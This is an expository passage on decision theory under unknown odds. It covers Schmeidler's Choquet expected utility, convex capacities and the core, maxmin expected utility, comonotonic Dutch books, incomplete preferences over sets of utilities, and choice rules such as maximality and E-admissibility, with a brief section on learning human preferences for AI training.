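Two acts are comonotonic if no pair of states exists such that one act yields more in the first state than in the second while the other act yields more in the second than in the first. Schmeidler requires that if *f* ≻ *g*, then

α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ α*g* + (1 − α)*h* for every α strictly between 0 and 1,

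but only when every two of the acts *f*, *g* and *h* are comonotonic.

The restriction exists because two acts can hedge each other only if they are not comonotonic. Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, illustrates this with an act that yields 17 in one state and 13 in another, and a second act that yields 1 and 7. An equal mixture yields 9 and 10. The mixture's payoffs differ by only 1 between the states, compared with 4 and 6 for the original acts, because each act yields more in the state where the other yields less.

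In the urn, the bets on blue and on yellow are each worth 0, but an equal mixture of them pays ½ on either colour and is worth ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. An equal mixture of the bet on blue and the bet on blue or yellow pays 1 on blue and ½ on yellow, and is also worth 1/3. These two bets are comonotonic, and 1/3 is the average of their values, 0 and 2/3, so the agent gains nothing from mixing them.

Schmeidler's theorem, which first circulated in a working paper in 1982, uses Anscombe and Aumann's setting. It assumes that the agent strictly prefers some act to another. The agent's preferences are then complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic and satisfy comonotonic independence if and only if there are a capacity *v* and a utility function *u* such that the agent ranks acts by

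∫ *u*(*f*) d*v*,

where *u*(*f*) is the expected utility of the lottery that *f* yields in each state and the integral is Choquet's. Monotonicity here means that the agent finds *f* at least as good as *g* if it finds the lottery from *f* at least as good in every state. The capacity is unique, and so is the utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If independence holds for all acts, the capacity is additive and the theorem reduces to Anscombe and Aumann's.

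The mathematics behind the theorem comes from Schmeidler's *Integral representation without additivity* (1986). A rule for valuing gambles is a Choquet integral if it never gives a better gamble a lower value, values a sure payoff of 1 at 1, and values the sum of two comonotonic gambles at the sum of their values. To see why, let *v*(*A*) be the value of a ticket that pays 1 on the event *A*. An act that pays 30 on red and 60 on blue pays the same as 30 tickets on "red or blue" plus 30 tickets on blue. These tickets are comonotonic because one event contains the other, so the act must be worth 30 · *v*(red or blue) + 30 · *v*(blue). Any gamble can be divided into layers like these, and the sum of their values is the Choquet integral.

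#### Doing without known odds

Schmeidler's axiom uses roulette lotteries to mix acts. Gilboa considers objective probabilities controversial, and derives the same formula in Savage's setting, where acts yield prizes directly. He uses an axiom about improvements in place of the sure-thing principle. If replacing one prize with a better one matters more on event *A* than on event *B* in one comparison of acts, the opposite cannot be true in another. The axiom applies only if the acts altered on *A* in the two comparisons are all comonotonic with one another, and so are the acts altered on *B*. Gilboa interprets Ellsberg's choices to mean that the weight of an event depends on which other events yield better or worse prizes.

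Gilboa's theorem needs at least three prizes that the agent values differently, whereas Savage needed only two. With two prizes, preferences between bets show which of two events has the larger capacity, but not how much larger it is. Savage could divide an event into equally likely parts and infer that each has an equal share of its probability, but this inference assumes additivity. Gilboa also assumes that events can be divided finely enough for the capacity to take every value between those of any two nested events. An urn with three colours has too few events for this, unless the agent can also bet on other events, such as tomorrow's exact temperature.

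### Uncertainty aversion and convex capacities

The theorem allows an agent to like unknown odds as well as dislike them. Schmeidler defines uncertainty aversion by the agent's attitude to hedging: if it is indifferent between *f* and *g*, it finds any mixture of the two at least as good as either. An agent whose preferences have the Choquet form is uncertainty averse in this sense exactly when its capacity is convex, which means that for all events *A* and *B*,

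*v*(*A* or *B*) + *v*(*A* and *B*) ≥ *v*(*A*) + *v*(*B*).

Comparing two pairs of tickets shows why this inequality is necessary. A ticket on *A* and a ticket on *B* together pay the same in every state as a ticket on "*A* or *B*" and a ticket on "*A* and *B*". The tickets in the second pair are comonotonic, so their combined value is exactly the left side of the inequality. If hedging never makes things worse, the first pair is worth at least the right side. The agent's cautious capacity satisfies the inequality. For "red or blue" and "red or yellow", for example, the left side is 1 + 1/3 and the right side is 2/3.

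Wakker builds this attitude into the independence axiom. He requires *f* ≻ *g* to survive mixing with *h* whenever *g* and *h* are comonotonic, even if *f* and *h* are not. Mixing with *h* can then hedge only *f*, the act the agent already prefers, and a pessimist should welcome that hedge. Replacing comonotonic independence with this axiom in Schmeidler's theorem yields exactly the convex capacities.

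Convexity and Ellsberg's choices do not always go together, however. Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, gives two capacities for the urn that show this:

| | Red | Blue | Yellow | Blue or yellow | Red with one other colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's choices, not convex | 8/24 | 7/24 | 7/24 | 13/24 | 12/24 |
| Opposite choices, convex | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

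In the first row, the capacities of blue and yellow add up to 14/24, more than the 13/24 for "blue or yellow". In the second row, the agent prefers to bet on blue over red, and on "red or yellow" over "blue or yellow", so it chooses the unknown odds both times.

Both capacities depart from the known odds. The second gives red 1/12, although a third of the balls are red. An agent's capacity could instead match those odds, with 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "blue or yellow", and treat blue and yellow alike. Convexity then limits the capacity of blue to at most 1/3 and that of "red or yellow" to at most 2/3, so the agent never prefers the unknown odds. Epstein directs his criticism at economists who apply Schmeidler's definition in Savage's setting, where the capacity is not tied to a roulette wheel.

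### The core

The core of a capacity is the set of probability functions that give every event at least its capacity. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where *v*(*A*) is the amount that a group *A* can earn on its own, and the core is the set of ways to share the total that give every group at least the amount it can earn on its own.

In the urn, a probability function in the core must give red at least 1/3 and "blue or yellow" at least 2/3. These add up to 1, so red has exactly 1/3, and blue can have any probability *b* from 0 to 2/3. The core is therefore the same as the set of reasonable distributions that Ellsberg described. The act that pays 30 on red and 60 on blue has an expected value of

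30 × 1/3 + 60*b* = 10 + 60*b*,

which ranges from 10 to 50. Its minimum is the Choquet value, 10.

If the capacity is convex, the Choquet integral of every act equals the act's lowest expected value over the core. The weights in the integral form a probability function in the core, and no other function in the core gives the act a lower expected value. An agent with a convex capacity therefore chooses as if the core were its credal set and it judged each act by the worst probability function in that set.

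Without convexity, this interpretation can fail. In Epstein's first example, every probability function in the core gives "blue or yellow" at least 14/24, but the agent values that bet at 13/24. The core can even be empty. An optimist who gives 0.6 to heads and 0.6 to tails has a valid capacity, and the Choquet integral values every bet on the coin, but no probability function gives both events at least 0.6.

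### The link to Walley's natural extension

A capacity can serve as a list of Walley's buying prices for tickets on events, but not every capacity gives coherent prices. The optimist's prices of 0.6 lead to a sure loss, and under Epstein's first capacity the price for "blue or yellow" is lower than the separate prices for blue and yellow imply. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) notes that when coherent prices for events form a convex capacity, which Walley's followers call a 2-monotone lower probability, their natural extension to any other gamble is the Choquet integral.

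The agent in the football example had buying prices of 0.3 for a win, 0.2 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss. The natural extension gives "win or draw" a price of 0.5. For the gamble that pays 10 on a win, 4 on a draw and −5 on a loss, the Choquet integral is

−5 + 9 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.3 = 1.3,

the same price that the combination of tickets gave. Finding it this way takes only a sorted list of payoffs and the prices of a few events, so one need not search through combinations of bets.

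The Choquet integral can be lower than the natural extension but never higher. The proof in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) compares the two one payoff step at a time. For each step up in payoff, the Choquet integral uses the lowest probability of getting at least that payoff, and different probability functions may give the lowest probability at different steps. The natural extension uses the same function for every step and takes the lowest total that any single function gives.

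Epstein's paper illustrates the difference with an urn that he credits to Jiankang Zhang. The urn holds 100 balls, each red, blue, green or white. Exactly 50 are red or blue, and 50 are green or blue. If *k* balls are blue, then *k* are also white, and there are 50 − *k* each of red and green. A gamble pays 2 on blue, 1 on red or green and nothing on white. This is the same as holding two tickets that each pay 1, one on "red or blue" and one on "green or blue". Each ticket has a known ½ chance of winning, so the gamble's expected value is 1 whatever *k* is, and this is its natural extension.

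The Choquet integral computed from the lowest probability of each event is only ½. The probability of drawing a colour other than white can be as low as ½, when *k* is 50, and that of drawing blue can be as low as 0, when *k* is 0. The integral uses both minimums, although no single urn has both. De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda (2008) show in *n-Monotone exact functionals* that coherent prices are Choquet integrals exactly when they satisfy a version of the convexity inequality for gambles. This version replaces "or" and "and" with the higher and lower of the two gambles' payoffs in each state.

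### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler then started from credal sets instead of capacities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final version published 1989) keeps Schmeidler's assumptions that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and that the agent strictly prefers some act to another. It adds uncertainty aversion as an axiom and replaces comonotonic independence with certainty-independence, under which mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state.

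Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there are a non-constant utility function *u* and a closed, convex credal set *M* such that the agent ranks acts by

min { *E*ₚ(*u*(*f*)) : *p* in *M* }.

The preferences determine *M* uniquely. Certainty-independence is weaker than comonotonic independence, because a constant act is comonotonic with every other act. Gilboa and Schmeidler also find it easier to judge, since people can picture a mixture with a constant act more readily than one with an arbitrary act. But the theory excludes the uncertainty-seeking agents that Schmeidler's theory allows, because uncertainty aversion is one of its axioms.

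Given the axioms, the agent's values for gambles meet Walley's three conditions for a coherent lower prevision. Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Walley, find the credal set by separating convex sets with a hyperplane. A maxmin agent thus values every gamble at the highest price Walley's agent would pay for it, but also ranks all gambles by these values, which Walley's agent does not do.

#### Credal sets that no capacity represents

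Maxmin expected utility and Schmeidler's theory make the same predictions when the capacity is convex and the credal set is its core. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out two ways a credal set can fail to match any capacity.

The lowest probabilities of events may not form a convex capacity, as in the urn with 100 balls. A maxmin agent who considers every value of *k* possible pays 1 for the gamble on the four colours. Any capacity that represented the agent would have to match the agent's prices for tickets on events, but under that capacity the gamble is worth only ½.

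Comonotonic independence fails here because comonotonic acts can still hedge each other across different possible odds, though not across states. A ticket on blue and a ticket on "any colour except white" are comonotonic, since one event contains the other. But every extra blue ball comes with an extra white one, so a change in *k* that makes one ticket more likely to win makes the other less likely.

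A credal set can also be smaller than the core of its own lowest probabilities, even when those probabilities form a convex capacity. Walley's judgements about the football match are an example, because the core of that capacity includes distributions that make a draw more likely than a win, which the judgements rule out. The gamble that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw is worth 0 to a maxmin agent with the original credal set, but its Choquet integral is −1/6.

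### A betting argument for capacities

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, adapt de Finetti's argument to non-additive probabilities. They define a book as a list of preferences, *f*₁ ≿ *g*₁, *f*₂ ≿ *g*₂ and so on, such that the sum of the preferred gambles pays less in every state than the sum of the others. A book is therefore an inconsistency within one person's preferences, and the definition involves no bookmaker or sequence of trades. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and every gamble must have a fair price.

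Given these assumptions, and with payoffs measured in utility, an agent's preferences contain no book exactly when it ranks gambles by their expected value under some probability function. The preferences of the agent with the cautious capacity therefore contain a book. It prefers a certain 0.34 to a ticket on red, a certain 0.01 to a ticket on blue, and a certain 0.01 to a ticket on yellow. These payments total 0.36, but the three tickets together always pay 1.

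Diecidue and Wakker reply that people can have good reasons for such preferences when the gambles hedge each other. They therefore exclude only comonotonic books, in which all the gambles on both sides are comonotonic. An agent's preferences contain no comonotonic book exactly when the agent ranks gambles by a Choquet integral. Ranking by a Choquet integral rules out these books because the Choquet value of a sum of comonotonic gambles is the sum of their values. The preferred gambles together must then be worth at least as much as the others, which would be impossible if they paid less in every state.

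This weakens the sure-loss objection to Schmeidler. An agent who holds all three tickets owns a certain 1, and will not sell even the ticket on blue for 0.01, because the other two tickets are worth only 1/3 without it. The agent's preferences add up to a loss only if its ranking of two gambles does not depend on what else it holds. Diecidue and Wakker regard this assumption as the real content of de Finetti's argument. Offers that arrive over time also raise the problem of dynamic inconsistency.

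The argument is less useful as a defence of non-additive probabilities. It shows what remains of de Finetti's principle if one allows hedging, but gives no independent reason to value hedges against unknown odds. Diecidue and Wakker themselves see the theory mainly as a description of how people choose, not as a standard of rationality.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Schmeidler's agent uses the same capacity for every act. Ozbek (2026), in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, lets the capacity depend on how well off the agent is overall, partly because experiments suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. The value *V* of an act *f* is then the solution of

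*C*(*f*) = *V*, where *C* uses the capacity *v*_V that belongs to the level *V* itself.

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the capacity of blue is 0.1 + 0.2*V*, where *V* is the value of the act. For an act that pays 0.5 on blue and 0 otherwise, *V* = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2*V*), or about 0.056. Adding 0.5 to both payoffs changes the equation to *V* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2*V*), which gives about 0.611. The value rises by about 0.556 because the agent gives blue more weight when it is better off. With a fixed capacity, the value would rise by exactly 0.5, and Ozbek proves that within the model this happens only if the capacity is fixed.

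A weaker axiom replaces comonotonic independence. If one of two comonotonic acts is better than the other, any mixture of them ranks strictly between them, and if they are equally good, any mixture is just as good. Observers can also measure the capacity at each level. If an agent is indifferent between *V* for certain and an act that pays *a* more than *V* on an event and *b* less than *V* otherwise, the event's capacity at that level is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The capacity may change because the agent sees more ambiguity or because it dislikes ambiguity more, and the model does not separate the two. The model also requires every act other than the best and worst constants to have a value strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes the cautious agent's capacity of 0 for blue.

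In another recent model, which Ozbek attributes to Payró, Takeoka and Xia (2026), the agent chooses a capacity for each act at a mental cost. Ozbek's agent must instead use the same capacity for all acts it finds equally good.

Other extensions relax Schmeidler's assumption that the agent maximises expected utility when the odds are known. In *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025), Zachary Van Oosten and Ruodu Wang divide Schmeidler's calculation into two stages. The agent first uses its capacity to assign each act a single distribution of payoffs, then evaluates that distribution. Schmeidler uses expected utility at the second stage, but Van Oosten and Wang allow almost any rule that ranks distributions and favours higher payoffs.

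In their version of Ellsberg's urn, the agent can take 1 dollar for certain or choose one of three bets, which pay 4 dollars on red, 6 on blue and 5 on yellow. The agent gives blue a weight of 0.25 and yellow 0.28, which add up to less than the 2/3 probability of drawing one or the other. With these weights, an agent that maximizes expected value ranks the bet on blue first and the certain dollar last, while one that maximizes the expected square root of the payoff ranks the certain dollar first and the bet on blue last. Aversion to unknown odds can therefore coexist with quite different attitudes to risk.

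*Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) gives axioms for an agent who also distorts known probabilities. Such an agent might value a known 1/3 chance of winning a prize of 1 at only 0.3. A bet's value then no longer directly gives the capacity of the winning event, but one can find that capacity by asking which known chance of the same prize the agent considers just as good.

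### An agent that can always compare

Schmeidler, Gilboa, and Gilboa and Schmeidler all assume complete preferences, as do the extensions from 2025 and 2026. In these theories, caution about unknown odds lowers the value of an act, but the agent can still compare it with any other act.

The test of small improvements distinguishes this caution from incomparability. The cautious agent is indifferent between a ticket on blue and a ticket on yellow, both worth 0. Adding 0.01 to one ticket's payoff on every colour makes the agent strictly prefer that ticket. For Bewley's agent with the same credal set, exchanging the yellow ticket for the blue one has an expected value anywhere from −2/3 to 2/3. The same bonus barely shifts this range, so the agent still prefers neither ticket. Doubling only the prize on blue would also leave the cautious agent indifferent, but because its capacity for blue is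 0, not because it cannot compare the tickets.

If the ticket on blue costs 1/3, the cautious agent values both buying and selling it at −1/3, so it prefers to refuse both, while Bewley's agent refuses by inertia. Schmeidler therefore needs no status quo to explain why people refuse bets, but he has to treat every such refusal as a preference. His theory does not fit someone who refuses because they cannot compare the options, even if they make the same choice. Maxmin can still be used to complete that person's preferences when they have to choose, but the resulting ranking no longer shows which options they could compare before.

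## Incomplete values: sets of utility functions

In Bewley's theory, all incompleteness comes from belief, because the agent can compare any two options once it knows the state. But people can also be unsure what they value. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a college graduate deciding whether to enter medical school. She may not know how likely she is to succeed there, or how much she would like life as a physician. Weirich thinks further reflection may not settle either question, because it cannot replace missing information or experience.

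Suppose she learns that she would certainly qualify, and that she could certainly become a musician too. If she still cannot rank the two careers, no credal set can represent her preferences, because she is no longer unsure of the odds.

### Unanimity among utility functions

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a representation for such preferences when all the odds are known. The agent has a set *W* of utility functions, and for any two lotteries *p* and *q* over outcomes *c*,

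*p* ≿ *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*c*)*u*(*c*) ≥ Σ *q*(*c*)*u*(*c*) for every *u* in *W*.

The preferences must be transitive and continuous and satisfy independence, but they need not be complete. The proof resembles that of Bewley's theorem, except that probabilities and utilities exchange roles, as Nau puts it. The equation of the separating surface gives a number to each outcome instead of each state.

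Suppose the graduate's possible outcomes are medicine, music and an office job, and she has two utility functions. The first assigns these outcomes utilities of 10, 6 and 0, and the second assigns them 6, 10 and 0.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine for certain | 10 | 6 |
| Music for certain | 6 | 10 |
| Music with chance 0.9, otherwise the office | 5.4 | 9 |
| Music with chance 0.5, otherwise the office | 3 | 5 |
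| A coin toss between medicine and music | 8 | 8 |

She prefers medicine to the lottery that gives music with chance 0.5, because both utility functions rank medicine higher. She has no preference between medicine and music, or between medicine and music with a 10% risk of the office job, although she prefers music without that risk to music with it. The two careers are therefore incomparable by the test of small improvements. Medicine becomes the better option only when the chance of music falls to 0.6.

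Tossing a coin between the careers does not help her, because the toss is better than medicine by the second function and worse by the first. A coin toss can cancel uncertainty about odds, as it did in Ellsberg's urn, but here she has no uncertainty about the odds.

The two columns of the table have no common unit. Multiplying every number in the second by 100 would leave all her preferences unchanged, so the table does not show that she would like medicine on one view exactly as much as music on the other. Adding the average of the two functions to the set would also leave her preferences unchanged, because any lottery with a higher expected utility than another under both functions also has a higher one under their average.

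When the outcomes are sums of money, having several utility functions usually means that the agent's attitude to risk is unsettled. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure how unsettled it is by the range of sure payments that the agent cannot rank against a lottery. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth 50 dollars if utility is proportional to money, and 25 dollars if utility is the square root of the payoff. Someone with both utility functions cannot rank this lottery against any sum between 25 and 50 dollars, so the range is 25 dollars wide.

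Incomplete values can also violate the standard continuity axiom. Suppose someone is sure that music is better than the office and worse than medicine, but has no idea where it lies between them. Their values are represented by the set of all utility functions that assign 0 to the office, 1 to medicine, and a number strictly between 0 and 1 to music. The axiom requires some lottery between medicine and the office to be better than music. But some of these functions rank music above even a 99% chance of medicine, and the same is true for any chance short of certainty. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, use an example like this to argue that the axiom is too strong without completeness. They replace it with a condition on sequences of preferences, which the preferences in this example satisfy.

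#### What the set of functions means

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets each utility function as one of the tastes or risk attitudes the agent might have in future. One could then object that incomplete values are just incomplete beliefs about oneself. The graduate could treat "I will enjoy medicine more" as a state, give it a probability and use that probability to average the two utility functions.

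But averaging the two functions requires a common unit, which her preferences do not provide. The objection also applies only to some cases. In an example from Karni and Vierø, a patient chooses between 20 years at 70% of full quality of life and 15 years at 90%. The patient may know exactly what each would be like. If the patient still cannot decide how much length of life should count against quality, a better forecast will not help.

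### Beliefs or tastes, but not both

The model for known odds can be extended to horse races by adding a single probability function over the states. The extended model has one probability and many utilities, whereas Bewley's has many probabilities and one utility. Ok and colleagues give axioms for the extended model. They also show that, given independence and continuity, preferences fit one model or the other exactly when they satisfy a single "partial completeness property". An agent with such preferences may be indecisive in beliefs or in tastes, but not in both.

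Giving each state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, turns an act into a lottery with known odds, in which each state's outcome has that state's weight as its probability. The property requires that, for every act, some choice of weights yields a lottery that the agent finds at least as good as the act.

Consider an act that leads to medicine if a certain horse wins and to music if it loses:

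- If the graduate gives the horse a probability of exactly 0.4, a lottery with a 0.4 chance of medicine is just as good as the act by both utility functions.
- If her probability runs from 0.3 to 0.6 but she has only the first utility function, medicine for certain is at least as good as the act.
- If she has both the range and the two functions, no weight works. The first function requires a chance of medicine of at least 0.6, because the horse may be that likely to win. The second requires a chance of at most 0.3.

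The property clearly separates the two models from everything else, but it is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality. A graduate who is unsure about both her chances and her values violates it, and her ignorance of horses is no reason for her to settle what she wants from a career.

### When both are unsettled

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, give two sets of axioms for agents whose beliefs and tastes are both incomplete. In the simpler form of the representation, which Karni and Vierø also use, the agent has a credal set *M* and a set *W* of utility functions, and

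*f* ≻ *g* if and only if Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*g*(*s*)) for every *p* in *M* and every *u* in *W*,

where *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the expected utility of the lottery that *f* yields in state *s*. Bewley's model is the special case in which *W* has one member. The more general form uses a set of fixed pairs (*p*, *u*).

Under an important axiom called dominance, if the agent prefers *g* to receiving each of *f*'s possible lotteries for certain, it must also prefer *g* to *f*. For example, someone who prefers a given job to a career in medicine, and also to one in music, must prefer that job to letting a horse race decide between the two.

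Galaabaatar and Karni start from strict preference, so they need another way to tell indifference from incomparability. They count *f* as at least as good as *g* if every act better than *f* is also better than *g*, and two acts as indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. By this definition, the graduate is not indifferent between medicine and music, because medicine with a higher salary is better than medicine but not better than music.

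Theorems of this kind have usually needed stronger assumptions about prizes. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) reports that the models with one source of incompleteness allow any compact set of prizes, such as all sums from 0 to 100 dollars, while the characterisation with both sources assumes a finite number of prizes. Borie has since extended the result to Savage's setting, with fewer restrictions on outcomes, in *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom*.

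#### Why averaging pairs goes wrong

Walley could add weighted averages to a credal set without changing any preference. The same is true of a set of utility functions used with a single probability, but not of a set of pairs of probabilities and utility functions. Suppose two partners must jointly enter one of two raffles. The prizes are a car and a piano. Both partners value the car at 1 and winning nothing at 0.

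- Raffle A gives a 10% chance of the car whatever the weather and, if it rains, a further 50% chance of the piano.
- Raffle B gives a 50% chance of the car if it rains, and nothing otherwise.

If rain has probability *p* and the piano has utility *u*, raffle A is worth 0.1 + 0.5*pu* and raffle B is worth 0.5*p*.

| | Probability of rain | Utility of the piano | Raffle A | Raffle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
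| First partner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Second partner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Both partners prefer raffle A, but someone whose position is halfway between theirs on both questions prefers raffle B. Adding this compromise to the set would therefore remove a preference that the partners share.

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no compromise works if two agents differ in both beliefs and values and agree on the ranking of at least two prizes. Only the agents' own two probability-utility pairs respect every strict preference they share, so the set of suitable pairs consists of two isolated points.

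Averaging the partners' valuations of whole acts, instead of their probabilities and utilities, shows why. The averaged valuation does rank raffle A above raffle B, at 0.27 to 0.25. In it, rain has a probability of 0.5, but the piano is worth 0.68 if it rains and 0.32 if it does not, although neither partner thinks that the weather affects the piano's value. This happens because the second partner, who likes the piano, also thinks rain likely, and so counts for more in that state. Whenever the two agents differ in both probabilities and utilities, a weighted average of their valuations makes utility depend on the state in some such way.

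The theorem implies that a group of two can act like a single expected utility maximiser and respect all its members' shared preferences only by adopting one member's beliefs and values entirely. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that every shared preference deserves respect. The first partner likes raffle A mainly because it can pay out in dry weather, and the second because the piano is nearly as good as the car. Each thinks the other's reason rests on a mistake or an odd taste, so their agreement may seem accidental. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that Isaac Levi restricts the principle of respecting shared preferences, but they are unwilling to do so themselves. A model of incomplete preferences does not have to settle how groups should decide, but it must allow sets with gaps if it is to represent the partners' shared preferences exactly.

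#### A weaker state-independence axiom

These gaps also make the proofs harder, because a flat surface can separate a point from a convex set but not always from a set with gaps. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead extend the incomplete preferences one comparison at a time until they are complete. Nau works with the larger, convex set of valuations that may depend on the state, and then looks for the pairs within it.

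Nau finds that dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms is not enough to represent preferences by a set of probability-utility pairs. Their state-independence axiom extends a preference between two lotteries from one state to another. When the agent can rank few lotteries, the axiom has few preferences to extend, and it guarantees only that at least one pair fits the preferences. In one of Nau's examples, the axioms imply only that an act is worth at least 0.5, although every pair that fits the agent's stated preferences makes it worth at least 0.564. Nau removes this gap with a stronger axiom, which extends preferences between states even when the lotteries are mixed with other acts.

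With strict preferences, there may be no fitting pair at all. Suppose the partners also share a strict preference for the piano over a 20% chance of the car, and for an 80% chance of the car over the piano. The first preference excludes the first partner's pair and the second excludes the other partner's, so no pair is left. Seidenfeld and colleagues show with a similar example that such preferences can still satisfy their version of the axioms. Their theorem therefore guarantees only "almost" state-independent utilities, whose dependence on the state can be made as small as one likes.

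### Which source is responsible?

An observer who sees only that someone declines to rank two options may be unable to tell whether beliefs or values are responsible. Consider again the ticket that pays 100 dollars if a new drug passes its trial, and two investors who are asked to compare it with cash:

| | Probability that the drug passes | Utility of money | Sums the investor cannot rank against the ticket |
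|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 0.3 to 0.6 | proportional to money, or its square root | 9 to 60 dollars |
| Second investor | 0.09 to 0.6 | proportional to money | 9 to 60 dollars |

The first investor's lower limit comes from the lowest probability and the square-root utility, which together make the ticket worth (0.3 × 10)² = 9 dollars. The second investor has no doubts about how to value money but leaves the same comparisons open.

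Karni and Vierø describe better questions, the first of which asks each investor to compare the ticket with a roulette bet that pays the same 100 dollars with a known chance *r*. Attitudes to risk don't affect the answer, because both options have the same two payoffs and the one more likely to pay is better under every utility function. The first investor is undecided when *r* is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second when it is between 0.09 and 0.6. Karni and Vierø prove that in the model with separate sets *M* and *W*, this range always equals the range of the agent's probabilities, whatever the stakes. Comparing a roulette bet with cash then isolates the uncertainty about values. For an even chance of 100 dollars, the first investor is undecided from 25 to 50 dollars, while the second values the bet at exactly 50.

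The method depends on the assumption, which Nau considers untestable, that money matters equally whether or not the drug passes. A third investor, who has the disease that the drug treats, shares the first investor's two attitudes to risk and gives the drug a probability of exactly 1/2. This investor knows only that money will matter between 3/7 and 3/2 times as much if the drug passes as if it doesn't. If money matters *k* times as much, a probability of 1/2 has the same effect on choices between bets as a probability of *k*/(1 + *k*), which here ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. The third investor therefore makes exactly the same choices as the first, even though the first is unsure about the drug and the third about the value of money.

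Other evidence may help to tell the two apart. Trial results should narrow the first investor's range, whereas the third may need to learn what life after a cure is like. But an observer who reasons this way is relying on more than the investors' choices.

### Learning values from forced choices

The same difficulty arises for a machine that learns what people want from their choices. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, usually without letting them say they cannot compare them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to the learner. Someone who cannot rank a kind answer against a blunt but more useful one may pick the first today and the second next week. A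 learner that assumes complete preferences must treat at least one of these choices as a mistake.

The proof assumes that the person knows their own preferences, the learner does not, and they communicate only through the person's choices. The learner's sole aim is to satisfy those preferences. There are finitely many states, and an outcome's value may depend on the state. The most important assumption for this result is that the person must always pick an answer and may choose at random between incomparable ones. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the learner's model must allow for incomplete preferences. If the person instead always used the same one of their utility functions to choose between incomparable answers, they would look perfectly rational. The learner would then mistake that function for everything the person values, and the error could go unnoticed.

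## How to choose when the probabilities disagree

An agent that must choose between two options it cannot compare may pick either, because it prefers neither to the other. Choices among three or more options are harder. After ruling out every option to which it prefers another available option, an agent with incomplete preferences may still have several left, and theorists disagree about whether it may pick any one of them.

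Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with bets on a coin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability *p* between 0.2 and 0.8 (their own range is slightly narrower). The gamble *f* pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, *g* pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads, and *h* pays 0.4 either way. The expected utilities are *p* for *f*, 1 − *p* for *g* and 0.4 for *h*. Under the unanimity rule, the agent cannot compare any two of these gambles, because their order depends on *p*. The expected utility of *f* is lower than that of *h* if *p* is less than 0.4 and higher if *p* is more, and the order of *g* and *h* changes at 0.6.

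### Four rules

Let *M* be the agent's credal set. Four rules for choosing from a list of options are:

- Interval dominance forbids *d* if some other option *e* has a lowest expected utility above the highest expected utility of *d*.
- Maximality forbids *d* if the agent prefers some available *e*, that is, if *E*ₚ(*e*) > *E*ₚ(*d*) for every *p* in *M*.
- E-admissibility permits *d* only if some *p* in *M* makes it best, so that *E*ₚ(*d*) ≥ *E*ₚ(*e*) for every available *e*.
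- Maxmin permits only the options whose lowest expected utility over *M* is highest.

The gambles *f*, *g* and *h* separate the last three rules. A fourth gamble, *k*, which pays 1.1 on heads and loses 0.5 on tails, separates the first two:

| Option | Expected utility | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0.2 to 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | no |
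| *g* | 0.2 to 0.8 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *h* | 0.4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| *k* | −0.18 to 0.78 | yes | no | no | no |

E-admissibility forbids *h* because no value of *p* makes *h* at least as good as both *f* and *g*. *h* is at least as good as *f* only if *p* is at most 0.4, and at least as good as *g* only if *p* is at least 0.6. Maximality permits *h* because it compares options two at a time, and neither *f* nor *g* is better than *h* throughout the range.

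The agent prefers *f* to *k* because *f* is better by 0.5 − 0.6*p*, which is at least 0.02. Interval dominance does not rank *f* above *k* because it compares the value of *k* when *p* is 0.8 with the value of *f* when *p* is 0.2, although the coin cannot have both probabilities at once.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. The first holds because if some probability makes an option best, no other option can beat it under every probability. The second holds because if the lowest expected value of option *e* is above the highest expected value of option *d*, then *e* beats *d* under every probability, so *d* is not maximal.

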